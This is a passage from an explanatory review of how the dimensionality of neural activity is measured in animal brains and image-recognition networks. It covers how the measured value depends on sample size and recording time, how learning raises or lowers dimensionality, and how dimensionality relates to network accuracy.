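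A value far below both limits would be more informative, because it would be evidence of a further constraint in the circuit. Gao and colleagues describe an artificial example, a network whose connections amplify activity in a few directions and weaken it in all others. By contrast, a random surface that is smooth but otherwise unstructured reaches the bound.

According to the theory, however, small recordings can recover the shape of neural activity if each activity pattern involves many neurons. The number of neurons needed for a given accuracy then grows only with the logarithm of the task complexity and of the total number of neurons in the region. If each pattern involves only a few neurons, a small sample can badly distort the shape.

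### More images and more neurons

If simple experiments keep dimensionality low, richer ones should raise it. *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Carsen Stringer and colleagues, 2019) reports this effect in recordings of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. A reanalysis by Fadanni and colleagues put the linear dimensionality at about 30 when the mice saw 32 images and about 1,000 when they saw 2,800. Noise does not explain the increase, because Stringer's team counted only variation that recurred when an image was repeated.

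Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, found a similar pattern in fMRI scans of people who each viewed about 10,000 natural scenes. The researchers used some of the images to find axes of shared variation, then checked whether responses to repeats of other images still varied together along those axes. Single axes were often too noisy to detect, so they averaged over groups of neighbouring ones.

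The variance along each axis fell as a power law of the axis's rank, so each tenfold increase in rank divided the variance by roughly the same factor. This held over nearly four orders of magnitude in rank, with no point beyond which the axes held only noise. Gauthaman and colleagues therefore call the dimensionality of these representations "ill-defined". They think an estimate for the visual cortex probably reflects the number of images or recording channels rather than a property of the cortex.

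A simple calculation shows how much the answer then depends on the measure. Suppose the variance along axis k is 1/k^1.6, which is close to the decline they fitted to the human data. (They warn that the exponent depends on the estimation method, so the values below are only illustrative.)

| Axes with reliable signal | Components at 90% | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 15 | 4.1 |
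| 1,000 | 23 | 4.4 |
| 10,000 | 26 | 4.5 |

A larger experiment could raise the number of reliable axes a thousandfold while the participation ratio stayed below 5. One laboratory could then correctly report that dimensionality grows without limit because it counted reliable axes, and another could correctly report that it levels off because it used the participation ratio.

In *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024) imaged a million neurons across the mouse cortex and found that dimensionality kept growing with the number of neurons recorded. Half of the variance lay in 16 dimensions related to behaviour. According to Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*, more than 90% of the dimensions were not linked to the animals' spontaneous movements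 or to sensory input. Alipasha Vaziri, who led the work, suggests that earlier estimates were lower because researchers could not record enough neurons. He says nobody knows what the additional dimensions do. They may reflect internal states such as hunger, so their number is not yet evidence of more complex thought.

Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, reached a different result using the participation ratio. They rewrote it in terms of how strongly the neurons vary together:

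participation ratio = N / (1 + v² + (N − 1) × (m² + s²))

- N is the number of neurons.
- v measures how unequal the neurons' variances are.
- m is the average covariance between two neurons.
- s measures how widely the covariances differ from pair to pair.

All three statistics are relative to the average variance across neurons. As N grows, the participation ratio approaches 1/(m² + s²), so even weak correlations eventually stop it from rising.

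Dahmen and colleagues estimated these statistics from recordings of 125 to 520 neurons in the mouse visual cortex, and calculated that the participation ratio would level off once a few thousand neurons were recorded. They tested the method by using samples of 275 neurons to predict the dimensionality of much larger recordings from the frontal cortex, and the predictions agreed well with the measured values. The participation ratio still reached the hundreds. They note that measures like the one Manley and colleagues used, which count significant dimensions without weighting them by variance, may behave differently.

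### A random network that matches the motor cortex

Neuroscientists have often taken low dimensionality as a sign that a circuit's wiring has some special organisation. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026) tested this inference in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* by asking whether a network without such organisation would have equally low dimensionality. In their model, the connection strengths are random and large enough for the activity to fluctuate chaotically. Each unit also receives a constant random input that represents the animal's current situation.

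A recording can capture only the patterns that occur while it lasts. For recordings much longer than the autocorrelation time τ, the theory gives approximately:

measured dimensionality = 1 / (1/D + τ/T)

T is the length of the recording, and D is the dimensionality that an infinitely long recording would show. The table shows the formula's results for two hypothetical networks.

| Length of recording (T/τ) | Measured value if D = 20 | Measured value if D = 200 |
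|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 16.7 | 66.7 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 167 |

A reach lasts about a second, and τ in the cortex is often around 100 milliseconds, so experiments on reaching belong in the top row. In that row, a tenfold difference between the networks shrinks to a difference of about three dimensions. Repeating the reach and averaging the trials would not help, because the average still covers only one second.

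Zhao and colleagues compared a simulated random network of 800 units with the monkey recordings that Gao and colleagues had analysed. For time windows longer than τ, the network's dimensionality was as low as that of the recordings. For shorter windows the two did not match, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to details of single neurons that the model omits. They also advise caution about the agreement at longer windows, because the theory is least reliable for networks with strong input.

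This does not show that the motor cortex has random wiring. At the longer windows, the model's possible values span only about three dimensions and differ little from the prediction for neurons with no connections at all. Many kinds of network would pass such a test. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose four further measurements:

- **Dimensionality as input strengthens.** In the random network, the long-run dimensionality of the fluctuations rises by about half as the input grows, then falls.
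- **Average activity in two situations.** Its similarity should decline only slightly with stronger input and then level off. This mainly tests the model's assumptions about single neurons, so it is a weak test of wiring.
- **Direction of the fluctuations in two situations.** In the random network, the main directions soon diverge as input strengthens, even if average activity remains similar. If they stayed aligned in a real brain, its wiring would probably have additional structure.
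- **Dimensionality across many situations.** The dimensionality of the average responses should grow along a predictable curve as the experimenter adds situations.

*Dimensionality, information and learning in prefrontal cortex* already provides some data for the fourth measurement. Its results fall close to the random network's curve, although the study counted the components needed to explain 80% of the variance, while the curve uses the participation ratio. Zhao and colleagues also ask experimenters to report dimensionality for several time windows, along with the autocorrelation time, which most papers leave out.

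A different test has distinguished a random network from a brain. Wang and colleagues recorded activity across the whole brain of larval zebrafish and ranked the variances along its principal components from largest to smallest. When they repeated this with smaller random samples of neurons, the curve of ranked variances kept nearly the same shape, whereas the curve for a randomly connected network changed shape.

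Dimensionality can still provide evidence about wiring when combined with a model of the network. In the theory of Dahmen and colleagues, the participation ratio of a large network, divided by its number of neurons, is (1 − R²)², where R measures how strongly the neurons drive one another. The network becomes unstable at R = 1. They infer values of R above 0.8 for 93% of the activity states they identified in the mouse visual cortex. Because R estimates the overall strength of the connections, circuits with very different arrangements of connections could have the same value.

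### Whether dimensionality causes behaviour

An accurate dimensionality figure could still describe a by-product of the brain's work. *Neural constraints on learning* (2014), by Patrick Sadtler and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment on this question. Monkeys used a brain-computer interface that converted the activity of neurons in the motor cortex into movements of a cursor on a screen. The researchers first identified the low-dimensional subspace that contained most of the neurons' shared activity. They then changed the mapping from activity to movement, so the monkeys had to learn to control the cursor again.

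If two neurons always fire at the same rate, their activity lies along a line. A monkey might move a cursor right by raising their combined rate. If a new mapping makes the same increase move the cursor left, the monkey can still control it with familiar activity patterns. If the cursor instead responds to the difference between the two rates, it will not move until the monkey makes the neurons fire at different rates. Sadtler's team compared these two kinds of mapping, and the monkeys learned the first kind far more readily.

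The researchers chose the mappings, so this is causal evidence, and Gao and colleagues cite it as showing that low-dimensional activity constrains learning. But the experiment varied whether a mapping fitted the subspace, not how many dimensions the subspace had. Another subspace with the same number of dimensions would have made different mappings easy to learn. The result shows that learning depends on the particular patterns available to a circuit, and a count of dimensions does not capture those.

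A mouse experiment bears more directly on mixed responses, which are central to the case for high dimensionality. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, Kira, Safaai and colleagues (2023) trained mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze. The walls were black or white at the start, then showed no cue for about a second. At the end, one arm was black and the other white, and the mouse had to turn towards the colour it had seen earlier. The correct turn was therefore an XOR of the remembered colour and the current layout.

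In the retrosplenial cortex, an area near the back of the brain involved in navigation and spatial memory, neurons carried on average 86% less information about this XOR on error trials than on correct ones. Neurons that responded to combinations of the two cues accounted for the loss, while those that tracked only one cue showed no significant change in the information they jointly carried about the correct turn. Memory was also weaker before errors, but the XOR signal was still reduced when the researchers compared trials with equally strong memory signals. The pattern resembles the loss of nonlinear responses in monkeys that were about to make a mistake.

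Error trials complicate this comparison because the mouse turns the wrong way, so a neuron that only signals the coming turn would also appear to lose information about the correct turn. Kira and colleagues reduced this problem by analysing the first second after the arms became visible and including movement in their statistical model. About 85% of the neurons with an XOR signal in that period also carried information about at least one cue, so they were not only signalling a turn.

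The team also used light to silence parts of the cortex. Silencing a wide stretch of the retrosplenial cortex throughout the trial cut accuracy to 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that the mice needed the area, but silencing removes memory and visual signals along with the mixed responses. Silencing it only while the mouse saw the first colour also impaired performance, when there was nothing yet to mix. Losing an XOR signal would tend to flatten the responses to the four types of trial, much as removing neuron C flattens the coloured shapes, but Kira and colleagues measured information and did not measure dimensionality.

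Neither experiment directly tested whether dimensionality affects behaviour. A direct test would change a population's dimensionality while keeping its average activity and its information about each variable the same, then check whether behaviour changed.

### Comparisons under matched sampling

Defenders of dimensionality can accept most of these objections and still use it to compare conditions. In the Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question*, Surya Ganguli, who helped develop the task-complexity bound, says dimensionality reflects both the complexity of a task and how the brain encodes it. If two measurements use the same task, neurons and recording time, a difference between them is more likely to come from the brain.

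Comparisons of dimensionality can be stable even when the absolute values are not. *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* reports recordings of 61 neurons in one monkey and 81 in another during films of gratings, natural scenes and noise. The dimensionality of the activity differed between films, and the films ranked in the same order over a wide range of sample sizes. Dahmen and colleagues compared activity states within single sessions, using the same neurons throughout, and found that the dimensionalities of two states typically differed by about half their average.

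The table applies their formula to three invented populations to show what can go wrong. Correlations are weaker in populations B and C, where m² + s² is 0.0005, than in A, where it is 0.002. The neurons have equal variances in A and B but unequal variances in C, where v² is 1.

| Neurons recorded | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 | 95 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 334 | 667 | 400 |
| 10,000 | 476 | 1,667 | 1,429 |

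B has a higher dimensionality than A at every sample size, but a laboratory that recorded 1,000 neurons from A and 300 from B would get 334 for A and 261 for B, and would conclude the opposite. Recording the same number of neurons from each would fix this, but equal samples don't always give the right ranking. With 100 neurons each, C appears to have fewer dimensions than A, but with 10,000 it has three times as many. Repeating the comparison at several sample sizes would reveal such a trend if the recordings are large enough.

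Measured dimensionality also depends on recording time. If activity changes twice as slowly in one condition, a recording of the same length contains half as many independent patterns, so measured dimensionality will fall even if the activity would eventually span just as many directions. The ratio of recording length to the timescale of the activity (T/τ) therefore matters more than recording length alone.

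The finding that dimensionality falls before monkeys make memory errors meets these standards fairly well, because the researchers compared the same neurons on the same task and ruled out differences in trial numbers and firing rates as explanations.

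## Whether learning raises or lowers dimensionality

Learning offers a good test of these views because an experimenter can compare the dimensionality of one brain area early and late in learning the same task. If a good representation keeps only task-relevant information, dimensionality should fall as an animal learns. If flexible thought depends on high dimensionality, there is little reason for learning to reduce it. If the best dimensionality depends on the task, the direction of change should depend on what the animal has to learn. Researchers have reported a fall, a rise, and a fall followed by a rise, but they did not all measure the same set of activity patterns.

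### Two monkeys and one new rule

Wójcik and colleagues began recording from two macaques on the first day the animals encountered an XOR rule. On each trial, a blue or green circle appeared, followed by a square or a diamond, and the combination determined whether the monkey would get a reward. The shapes were also either narrow or broad, but their width did not affect the reward. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes still, and looking away ended the trial. Over the sessions, they looked away more often on trials that would not bring a reward, which shows that they had learned to predict the outcome.

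The team recorded 376 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex and grouped the sessions into four stages. The table compares the first stage with the last. The P values come from one-sided tests, which check only for a change in the predicted direction.

| Measure | Change from first to last stage | P |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding of colour | Fell | 0.029 |
| Decoding of shape | Fell | below 0.001 |
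| Decoding of width | Fell | 0.032 |
| Decoding of XOR | No significant fall | 0.813 |
| Shattering dimensionality over 35 groupings | Fell | 0.01 |
| First component's share of variance | Rose from 0.466 to 0.581 | below 0.05 |

At first, linear readouts could extract colour, shape and their combination, as they could from the square of coloured shapes with one corner lifted. By the last stage, colour and shape had become harder to extract, but their combination had not.

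The fall in dimensionality was far from complete. The variance shares come from the average responses to four combinations of colour and shape, which can span at most three dimensions. If the second and third components split the remaining variance equally, the participation ratio fell from about 2.8 to about 2.4, whereas a code that held only the answer would have a ratio of 1. Shattering dimensionality also has a floor above chance. With a noiseless code for the XOR answer alone, decoding accuracy would be 100% for one of the 35 groupings, 75% for 16 and 50% for 18, an average of 63%.

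Wójcik and colleagues also scored how strongly each neuron responded to colour, to shape and to the XOR combination. In the first stage, they could not distinguish the distribution of scores from what random mixing of the three would produce. By the last stage, the distribution had moved significantly towards one in which neurons respond only to XOR, which the researchers call minimal selectivity.

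Some features of the study weaken these results. With two-sided tests, the P values for colour and width would double to about 0.06, although the falls in shape decoding and shattering dimensionality would remain significant. The team also advanced the electrodes by at least 62.5 micrometres before every session to find new neurons, then pooled neurons across sessions and both monkeys, so each stage of learning was measured in different cells. In the monkey with 17 sessions, the electrodes moved at least a millimetre in total, and some of the change between stages could be due to the neurons' locations rather than learning. The XOR readout might also have detected the monkey's anticipation of a reward, because the rewarded trials were exactly those on which the rule gave a yes.

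Wójcik and colleagues partly addressed this by reanalysing a second set of recordings, which another laboratory had made from four monkeys before and after they learned to report whether two shapes matched. Matching is also an XOR rule, but correct answers of both kinds earned a reward, so reward anticipation cannot explain a signal that separates matches from non-matches. These monkeys also had to respond rather than just look. The researchers again found that learning moved prefrontal activity towards minimal selectivity.

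### New colours under the old rule

Wójcik and colleagues then added two new colours, pink and khaki, for the same two monkeys. One meant the same as blue, so a square would bring a reward, and the other meant the same as green. The researchers call this meaning the context. They analysed activity before the shape appeared, when the monkeys could not yet know whether they would get a reward.

Activity patterns for four colours can span three dimensions, but only the context matters, so the patterns could shrink towards two points on a line. The recorded activity changed in that direction. Readouts distinguished new colours from familiar ones less accurately, and shattering dimensionality fell (P = 0.001), while the context stayed equally easy to decode.

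Neurons also came to encode the new colours in the same way as the old ones. In the first stage, a neuron's preference between blue and green did not predict its preference between the new colours (correlation −0.15, not significantly different from zero). By the last stage the correlation was 0.37, and a readout trained on one pair of colours worked better on the other pair than it had at the start.

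The monkeys looked away from unrewarded trials more selectively in their first three sessions with the new colours than in their first three sessions of the original task. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that the monkeys built on what they had learned earlier. The shared code for context was still weak at that point, so it is unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement, but the code for XOR carried over to the new colours almost at once.

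The neurons' responses changed in stages. At first, many neurons mainly signalled whether a colour was new. Their responses then looked randomly mixed, and later moved towards coding the context alone. Electrode movement is therefore less of a concern, because gradual drift through the tissue would not easily explain why mixed responses reappeared when the task changed.

### Why a minimal code might save firing

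Wójcik and colleagues propose that the brain drops irrelevant information because firing costs energy. Suppose that colour shifts a neuron's firing rate up or down by a, shape by b and the XOR combination by c. Averaged over the four stimuli, the squared shift is:

cost = a² + b² + c²

Only the XOR signal helps a readout predict the reward. If the colour, shape and XOR signals are equally strong, dropping colour and shape reduces the resources needed by two-thirds without weakening the XOR signal.

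Wójcik and colleagues tested the idea in artificial networks of 400 units. Networks penalized for firing ended with minimal selectivity, while those trained without the penalty had randomly mixed responses. Learning a rule therefore does not by itself make a network compress its representations. The test is limited because the networks received the XOR combination as an input and did not have to compute it. The researchers acknowledge that noise or different starting weights could also lead to a minimal code.

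The monkey recordings do not show whether the prefrontal cortex saved any energy, because the team rescaled each neuron's firing within each session before the analysis, which removed changes in its overall rate.

### Monkeys learning many pairs of pictures

*Dimensionality, information and learning in prefrontal cortex*, by Ramon Bartolo and colleagues, appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that learning expands prefrontal dimensionality. Two macaques repeatedly chose between two options, one rewarded on 70% of trials and the other on 30%. Each block of 80 trials introduced two new pictures. In object blocks, the better option was one of the pictures, wherever it appeared, while in direction blocks it was looking to one side, whichever picture was there. Partway through each block, the better and worse options swapped. The team recorded 585 to 1,026 neurons at once in each of six sessions.

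For each block, the researchers averaged the activity for each of the two choices and subtracted one average from the other. They did this before and after the swap and in two time windows, so the 12 blocks of each kind yielded 48 difference patterns. They needed 20 components to explain 80% of the variance in these patterns for object blocks and 14 for direction blocks. Dimensionality also grew faster when they added object blocks to the analysis than when they added direction blocks.

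These numbers measure how much the activity patterns differed from block to block once the monkeys had learned. They do not show that dimensionality rose within a block. Suppose that each of the two pictures in a block evokes one activity pattern, so that the line between the two patterns spans one dimension. Together, the lines from all 12 blocks span one dimension if they are parallel and 12 if they are all perpendicular to one another. Bartolo and colleagues say that the representation within a single block might be low-dimensional.

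Learning helped create the new directions. In the first trials of an object block, prefrontal activity did not distinguish the two pictures well, but it came to do so as the monkey learned what they were worth. A purely visual response would have distinguished them from the start.

The gap between 20 and 14 is harder to interpret because the pictures changed in every block while the directions stayed the same. The researchers expect that a wider range of directions would have raised the lower figure. Most of the gap also comes from one component. When they removed the strongest component from both kinds of block, the remaining difference was not significant (P = 0.092).

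The two monkey experiments therefore conflict less than they seem to. Wójcik and colleagues followed a small set of stimuli through weeks of training, while Bartolo and colleagues combined many pairs of pictures, each learned within 80 trials. The results agree about early learning. When Wójcik's monkeys first saw pink and khaki, their neurons coded the context along a largely separate axis from the one for blue and green, much as the neurons of Bartolo's monkeys used a partly new axis for each pair of pictures. The coding for pink and khaki moved towards the old axis only with further training. The coding for the picture pairs might have shifted in the same way if the monkeys had kept working with them.

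### A fall and then a rise in rats

Wakhloo and colleagues found that dimensionality fell and then rose in recordings from the hippocampus and medial prefrontal cortex of eight rats. Over eight sessions of about 20 minutes, the rats learned to alternate between the outer arms of a W-shaped maze, returning to the middle arm each time. In both brain areas, the participation ratio fell over the first four sessions, while the rats were improving quickly, and rose after their performance had largely levelled off.

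The researchers predicted each neuron's firing from the rat's position and velocity, then calculated the participation ratio of the predicted firing alone. This ratio rose throughout training, so they concluded that the early fall in dimensionality came from activity unrelated to navigation.

The participation ratio can fall overall while rising for activity related to one task, such as navigation. Suppose that navigation-related activity has variances of 3 and 1 along two axes, and unrelated activity has a variance of 1 along each of ten other axes. The participation ratio is 9.8 overall and 1.6 for navigation alone. If the navigation variances both become 2 and the unrelated variances shrink to 0.2, the overall ratio falls to 4.3 and the navigation ratio rises to 2.

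The later rise fits the theory that Wakhloo and colleagues developed for animals that learn many tasks about the same variables. In the best code, the variance along the axis for variable i is proportional to:

ωᵢ / (2p × ωᵢ + π × sum of all ω)

Here p is the number of training examples and ωᵢ is how much the variable itself varies. For two variables with variances of 10 and 1, the best code has a participation ratio of about 1.3 after one example, 1.7 after 10 and 2.0 after 100. (The theory assumes many variables, so these values only illustrate the trend.)

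The theory does not predict the fall in overall dimensionality during the first four sessions. Wakhloo and colleagues attribute it to the untrained brain starting far from the best code, and they saw similar changes early in the training of artificial networks. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means an early fall would not count against the theory. The rise in navigation-related dimensionality is better evidence, because the theory's prediction is about task-related activity. But position and velocity are only part of what the rats needed, since they also had to remember which outer arm they had visited last. Each estimate also uses only 19 prefrontal or 24 hippocampal units.

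Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, report another fall and rise, in a recurrent network and in the same rat recordings. Their result concerns a different quantity, called causal emergence. They summarise the activity in three dimensions and calculate:

emergence = I(summary now; summary next) − sum over units of I(unit now; summary next)

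The measure is high when the summary's current state predicts its next state better than the summed contributions of the separate units do. The network's summary has three dimensions throughout training, so the curve cannot show a change in the number of dimensions. The early dip may not depend on the task. *Invariance before structure* (2026) found the dip with or without the task, but found the later rise only when a network learns how the task unfolds over time.

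Rajpal and Goodman also trained a network to predict the next step of a ten-channel signal generated by three underlying variables. Without a small trainable layer between its 500 recurrent units and its output, the network learned the training signals but failed on rotated versions of them and on signals from new systems. It generalised best when this layer had ten units, but the layer's activity stayed close to three-dimensional, so the network had learned the signal's low-dimensional structure even though the layer had room for more dimensions.

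### Which explanations fit

Wójcik and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex may keep a high-dimensional code when an animal has to switch between conflicting tasks. A linear readout needs one axis to answer a single yes-or-no rule, but three to answer three unrelated rules separately. This fits the monkeys that switched between two hidden contexts, whose prefrontal activity still supported many groupings after they had mastered the task. It also fits two studies of human learning. Mack and colleagues found the most compression for the simplest rule, and Tang, Mattar and colleagues found higher-dimensional responses in fast learners when the task was to learn the values of many separate shapes (*Effective learning is accompanied by increasingly efficient dimensionality of whole-brain responses*, 2017). But these experiments differ in many other ways, and none of them varied the number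 of rules while keeping the stimuli the same.

The monkeys in the XOR experiment were trained on the whole task from their first session. Wójcik and colleagues point out that other laboratories often teach a complex task one part at a time, or in blocks where different information is relevant. This could encourage the brain to keep currently irrelevant information. The idea is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training animals on the same task in both ways. The experiment with pink and khaki is weak evidence against it, because the monkeys learned the new colours as a second stage and dimensionality still fell.

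In *Signatures of task learning in neural representations*, Gurnani and Cayco Gajic propose that the link between dimensionality and performance depends on the brain region. Similarly, *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that training an artificial network on images slightly raised dimensionality in its first layers and lowered it in its last ones.

The clearest test in brains comes from mice that learned to tell rough sandpaper from smooth with their whiskers. Han and Helmchen (2025), in *Coordinated multi-level adaptations across neocortical areas during task learning*, imaged three areas of the cortex and counted the components needed to explain 70% of the variance between trials, using the same number of neurons at each stage of learning. The count fell in the primary touch area and in one part of the parietal cortex, which combines information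 from several senses, but did not change in a neighbouring parietal area. Silencing either parietal area with light made trained mice less accurate, so the area where the count did not change also contributed to the task. Whether dimensionality falls with learning can therefore depend on the area, though dimensionality did not rise in any of the three.

*Dimensionality and Topological Stability of Neural Representations in the Human Brain* (2025) reports fMRI scans of students taken over the length of a university course. Lower intrinsic dimensionality in the angular gyrus, which supports abstract concepts, predicted better results, as did higher dimensionality in the temporal fusiform cortex, which processes complex visual information. The fusiform finding resembles the earlier one that people with higher-dimensional activity in face-selective regions remembered more names. These links do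 not show that learning raised or lowered dimensionality, because the students may have differed before the course began.

Region cannot be the main reason why the two macaque experiments point in opposite directions, since both teams recorded from the lateral prefrontal cortex.

**Time of measurement.** Gurnani and Cayco Gajic suggest that high-dimensional activity helps an animal search for a solution, and that dimensionality falls as the animal masters the skill. They describe an experiment in which animals controlled a cursor through a brain-computer interface. At first, variation private to each neuron contributed a lot to the cursor's movement, but with practice the animals relied more on variation shared across neurons. When the experimenters passed each signal through the interface separately, the shared signal moved the cursor faster and more directly.

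Dimensionality falls over this sequence but rises in the theory of Wakhloo and colleagues. The two are compatible if irrelevant activity shrinks during learning while the code for relevant variables grows. In the XOR task, the reward depends on a single combination, so little remains to expand once the irrelevant features fade. Navigation involves several continuous variables, so dimensionality can rise later. Of the explanations so far, this one accounts for most of the results, but it was devised after the results were known and combines evidence from different species, tasks and measures.

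### An experiment that could decide

One experiment could separate these explanations if every animal saw the same eight stimuli, made from two colours, two shapes and two widths. Mice would be more practical than monkeys, because the design needs four groups:

- **One rule:** the animals learn an XOR of colour and shape.
- **Three rules together:** from the first day, they alternate between that rule and two others, at least one of which depends on width.
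- **Three rules in stages:** they learn the same three rules one at a time and then alternate between them.
- **No rule:** they see the stimuli equally often, but rewards come at random.

The experimenters would record the same neurons in two brain areas from the first session until long after the animals had mastered the task. In each session, they would measure shattering dimensionality over the 35 groupings, using equal numbers of neurons and trials. They would also calculate the participation ratio separately for relevant and irrelevant features.

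| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Number of rules | Dimensionality falls with one rule and stays higher in both groups with three |
| Training in stages | The staged group ends higher than the group that learned the same rules together |
| Brain region | The two areas change in different directions in the same animals |
| Time of measurement | Every group with a rule follows a similar curve, though some move along it faster |
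| Familiarity with the stimuli | Dimensionality falls just as much without a rule |

More than one of these could be true, so the sizes of the effects would matter as much as their presence.

A final phase could test whether a fall in dimensionality makes behaviour less flexible. All the animals would switch to a new rule based on width, which the one-rule group had always been able to ignore. If flexibility has fallen, that group should learn the new rule more slowly, and more slowly still after longer training on the old one. *The Effect of Representational Compression on Flexibility Across Learning* reports this effect of longer training in both people and artificial networks. Networks that were also trained to reconstruct their inputs kept a higher dimensionality and lost less flexibility. An experimenter could try something similar in mice by making the reward depend on width in a small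 share of the early trials.

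## Whether dimensionality predicts how well image networks perform

Learning is in some ways easier to study in artificial networks than in animals, because researchers can record every unit, show hundreds of networks the same pictures and score each network on the same test. Even so, two early results on image-recognition networks seemed to conflict.

### Two results that seemed to conflict

*Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) examined 14 networks already trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection. They were AlexNet, eight VGG networks and five ResNet networks. The researchers estimated intrinsic dimensionality with the two-neighbour ratio, using 500 photographs from each of seven categories. Across the layers, dimensionality rose and then fell. In the VGG and ResNet networks,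 it peaked between 100 and 120, about 20–40% of the way through the network.

They then measured the dimensionality of the last hidden layer, just before the output, using about 2,000 photographs from all the categories. It ranged from about 12 in the deepest ResNet to about 25 in AlexNet. Networks with lower dimensionality made fewer errors on new photographs, where an error meant that the correct category was not among the network's five best guesses. The correlation between dimensionality and error rate was 0.94 across all 14 networks and 0.99 among the ResNets.

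Two control experiments linked the fall in dimensionality in the later layers to successful learning. In a network with random weights, dimensionality barely changed from layer to layer. In a small network trained to memorise randomly labelled handwritten digits, it grew in the later layers instead.

The early rise in dimensionality may only reflect the first layers removing irrelevant differences between images. Ansuini and colleagues added a random amount of brightness to each handwritten digit, which stretched the cloud of images along one direction and lowered its measured dimensionality from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on these images showed an early rise that was absent with the original digits, presumably because its first layers removed the differences in brightness. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) argues similarly that if one coordinate of a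 surface is stretched far enough, a finite sample of points looks like a line, and a network that undoes the stretching appears to add dimensions. With the artificial data in that study, dimensionality fell steadily through the layers.

Elmoznino and Bonner later found that networks with higher embedding dimensionality were better at predicting activity in the visual cortex and at learning new categories. This appears to contradict the earlier conclusion about performance.

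Both results could hold for the same networks, because a surface that can be described with few coordinates can curve through many linear dimensions. In the last hidden layer of one VGG network, Ansuini and colleagues needed about 200 principal components to explain 90% of the variance, but estimated the intrinsic dimensionality at about 18. The number of components also changed across layers in much the same way in trained and untrained networks, so this linear measure did not show the pattern they had found with the two-neighbour ratio.

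The relationship also depends on which layer is measured. Training lowered the intrinsic dimensionality of the VGG network's last hidden layer but greatly raised that of its middle layers. A study that compared middle layers could therefore find that higher dimensionality goes with better performance, even with the measure that Ansuini and colleagues used.

### Both measures on the same networks

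The best test of this explanation applies both kinds of measure to the same layer of the same networks. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) did this for 260 image networks in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*. They froze each network, fitted a linear readout to its final features and tested how well the readout classified images from six datasets. They then calculated rank correlations, which compare how two measures order the networks.

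The table shows results for CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, within four families of networks. The middle column uses effective rank divided by the number of features in the final layer, and "n.s." marks correlations that are not statistically significant.

| Family | Effective rank and accuracy | Effective rank per feature and accuracy | Intrinsic dimensionality and accuracy |
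|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.82 | 0.27 (n.s.) | −0.81 |
| RegNet | 0.90 | −0.54 | −0.56 |
| ResNet | 0.84 | −0.42 (n.s.) | −0.06 (n.s.) |
| Vision transformer | 0.60 | 0.11 (n.s.) | −0.56 |

Among the ConvNeXt networks, the more accurate ones had a higher effective rank and a lower intrinsic dimensionality. A researcher could use the same features to report that accuracy rises with dimensionality or that it falls, depending on the measure. The choice of measure is enough to produce a conflict like the one between the two earlier results, although this does not prove that it was the only cause.

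The kind of test seems to matter less. Ansuini and colleagues tested networks on categories they had learned, while Elmoznino and Bonner tested them on new ones. But when Arputharaj and colleagues fitted readouts to distinguish 102 kinds of flower, lower intrinsic dimensionality still went with higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.76 across all the networks. This was the strongest correlation in the six datasets, and the weakest was −0.18, for recognising scenes.

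Much of the apparent benefit of high effective rank may come from having a wider final layer. Effective rank cannot exceed the number of features in that layer, so networks with more features can score higher. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided effective rank by the number of features, the positive correlations in the table disappeared or reversed.

Intrinsic dimensionality was more robust. It remained related to accuracy on five of the six datasets after the researchers controlled for the number of parameters, the adjustable weights in a network. But it predicted accuracy much less well than the 2019 result had suggested, which was based on only five networks that differed mainly in depth. Among 64 ResNets, its correlation with accuracy on ImageNet was −0.45, and it had no significant correlation with accuracy on four of the other datasets.

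### Scores that need no labels

A reliable dimensionality score would be most useful for *self-supervised* networks, which learn from unlabelled images. In a common method, a network receives two altered versions of the same picture and learns to give them similar representations. It could do this by giving every picture the same representation, so the training also has to keep the representations of different pictures apart. If the representations vary along only a few directions, researchers call this *dimensional collapse*.

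*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) proposed using effective rank to detect such failures. During self-supervised training, a small additional network called a projector transforms the main network's features. The researchers pass 25,600 training images through both networks and put the projector's outputs in a matrix with one row per image. The RankMe score is the effective rank of this matrix, calculated from its singular values. The researchers draw on the same result by Cover that underlies the case for high dimensionality in brains.

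The RankMe study tested its score on 110 networks trained with five methods, varying settings that directly affect the rank. Within each method, a higher rank generally went with higher accuracy. Choosing the settings with RankMe instead of labels lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average. Varying the settings comes closer to an experiment on dimensionality than surveying finished networks does, although the settings also change other aspects of training.

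Garrido and colleagues describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. In theory, a readout's best possible accuracy on its training data stops improving once the rank exceeds the number of categories. Some networks with the maximum rank performed badly, and the highest rank did not always give the best result. Garrido and colleagues also advise against using RankMe to compare networks trained with different methods. Later users, including Arputharaj and colleagues, often apply RankMe to the main network's features instead of the projector's output, because public copies of a network usually leave out the projector.

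Another score, α-ReQ, describes how quickly variance declines from one principal component to the next. It assumes the kind of power law that Gauthaman and colleagues found in the visual cortex:

variance of component k ∝ 1 / k^α

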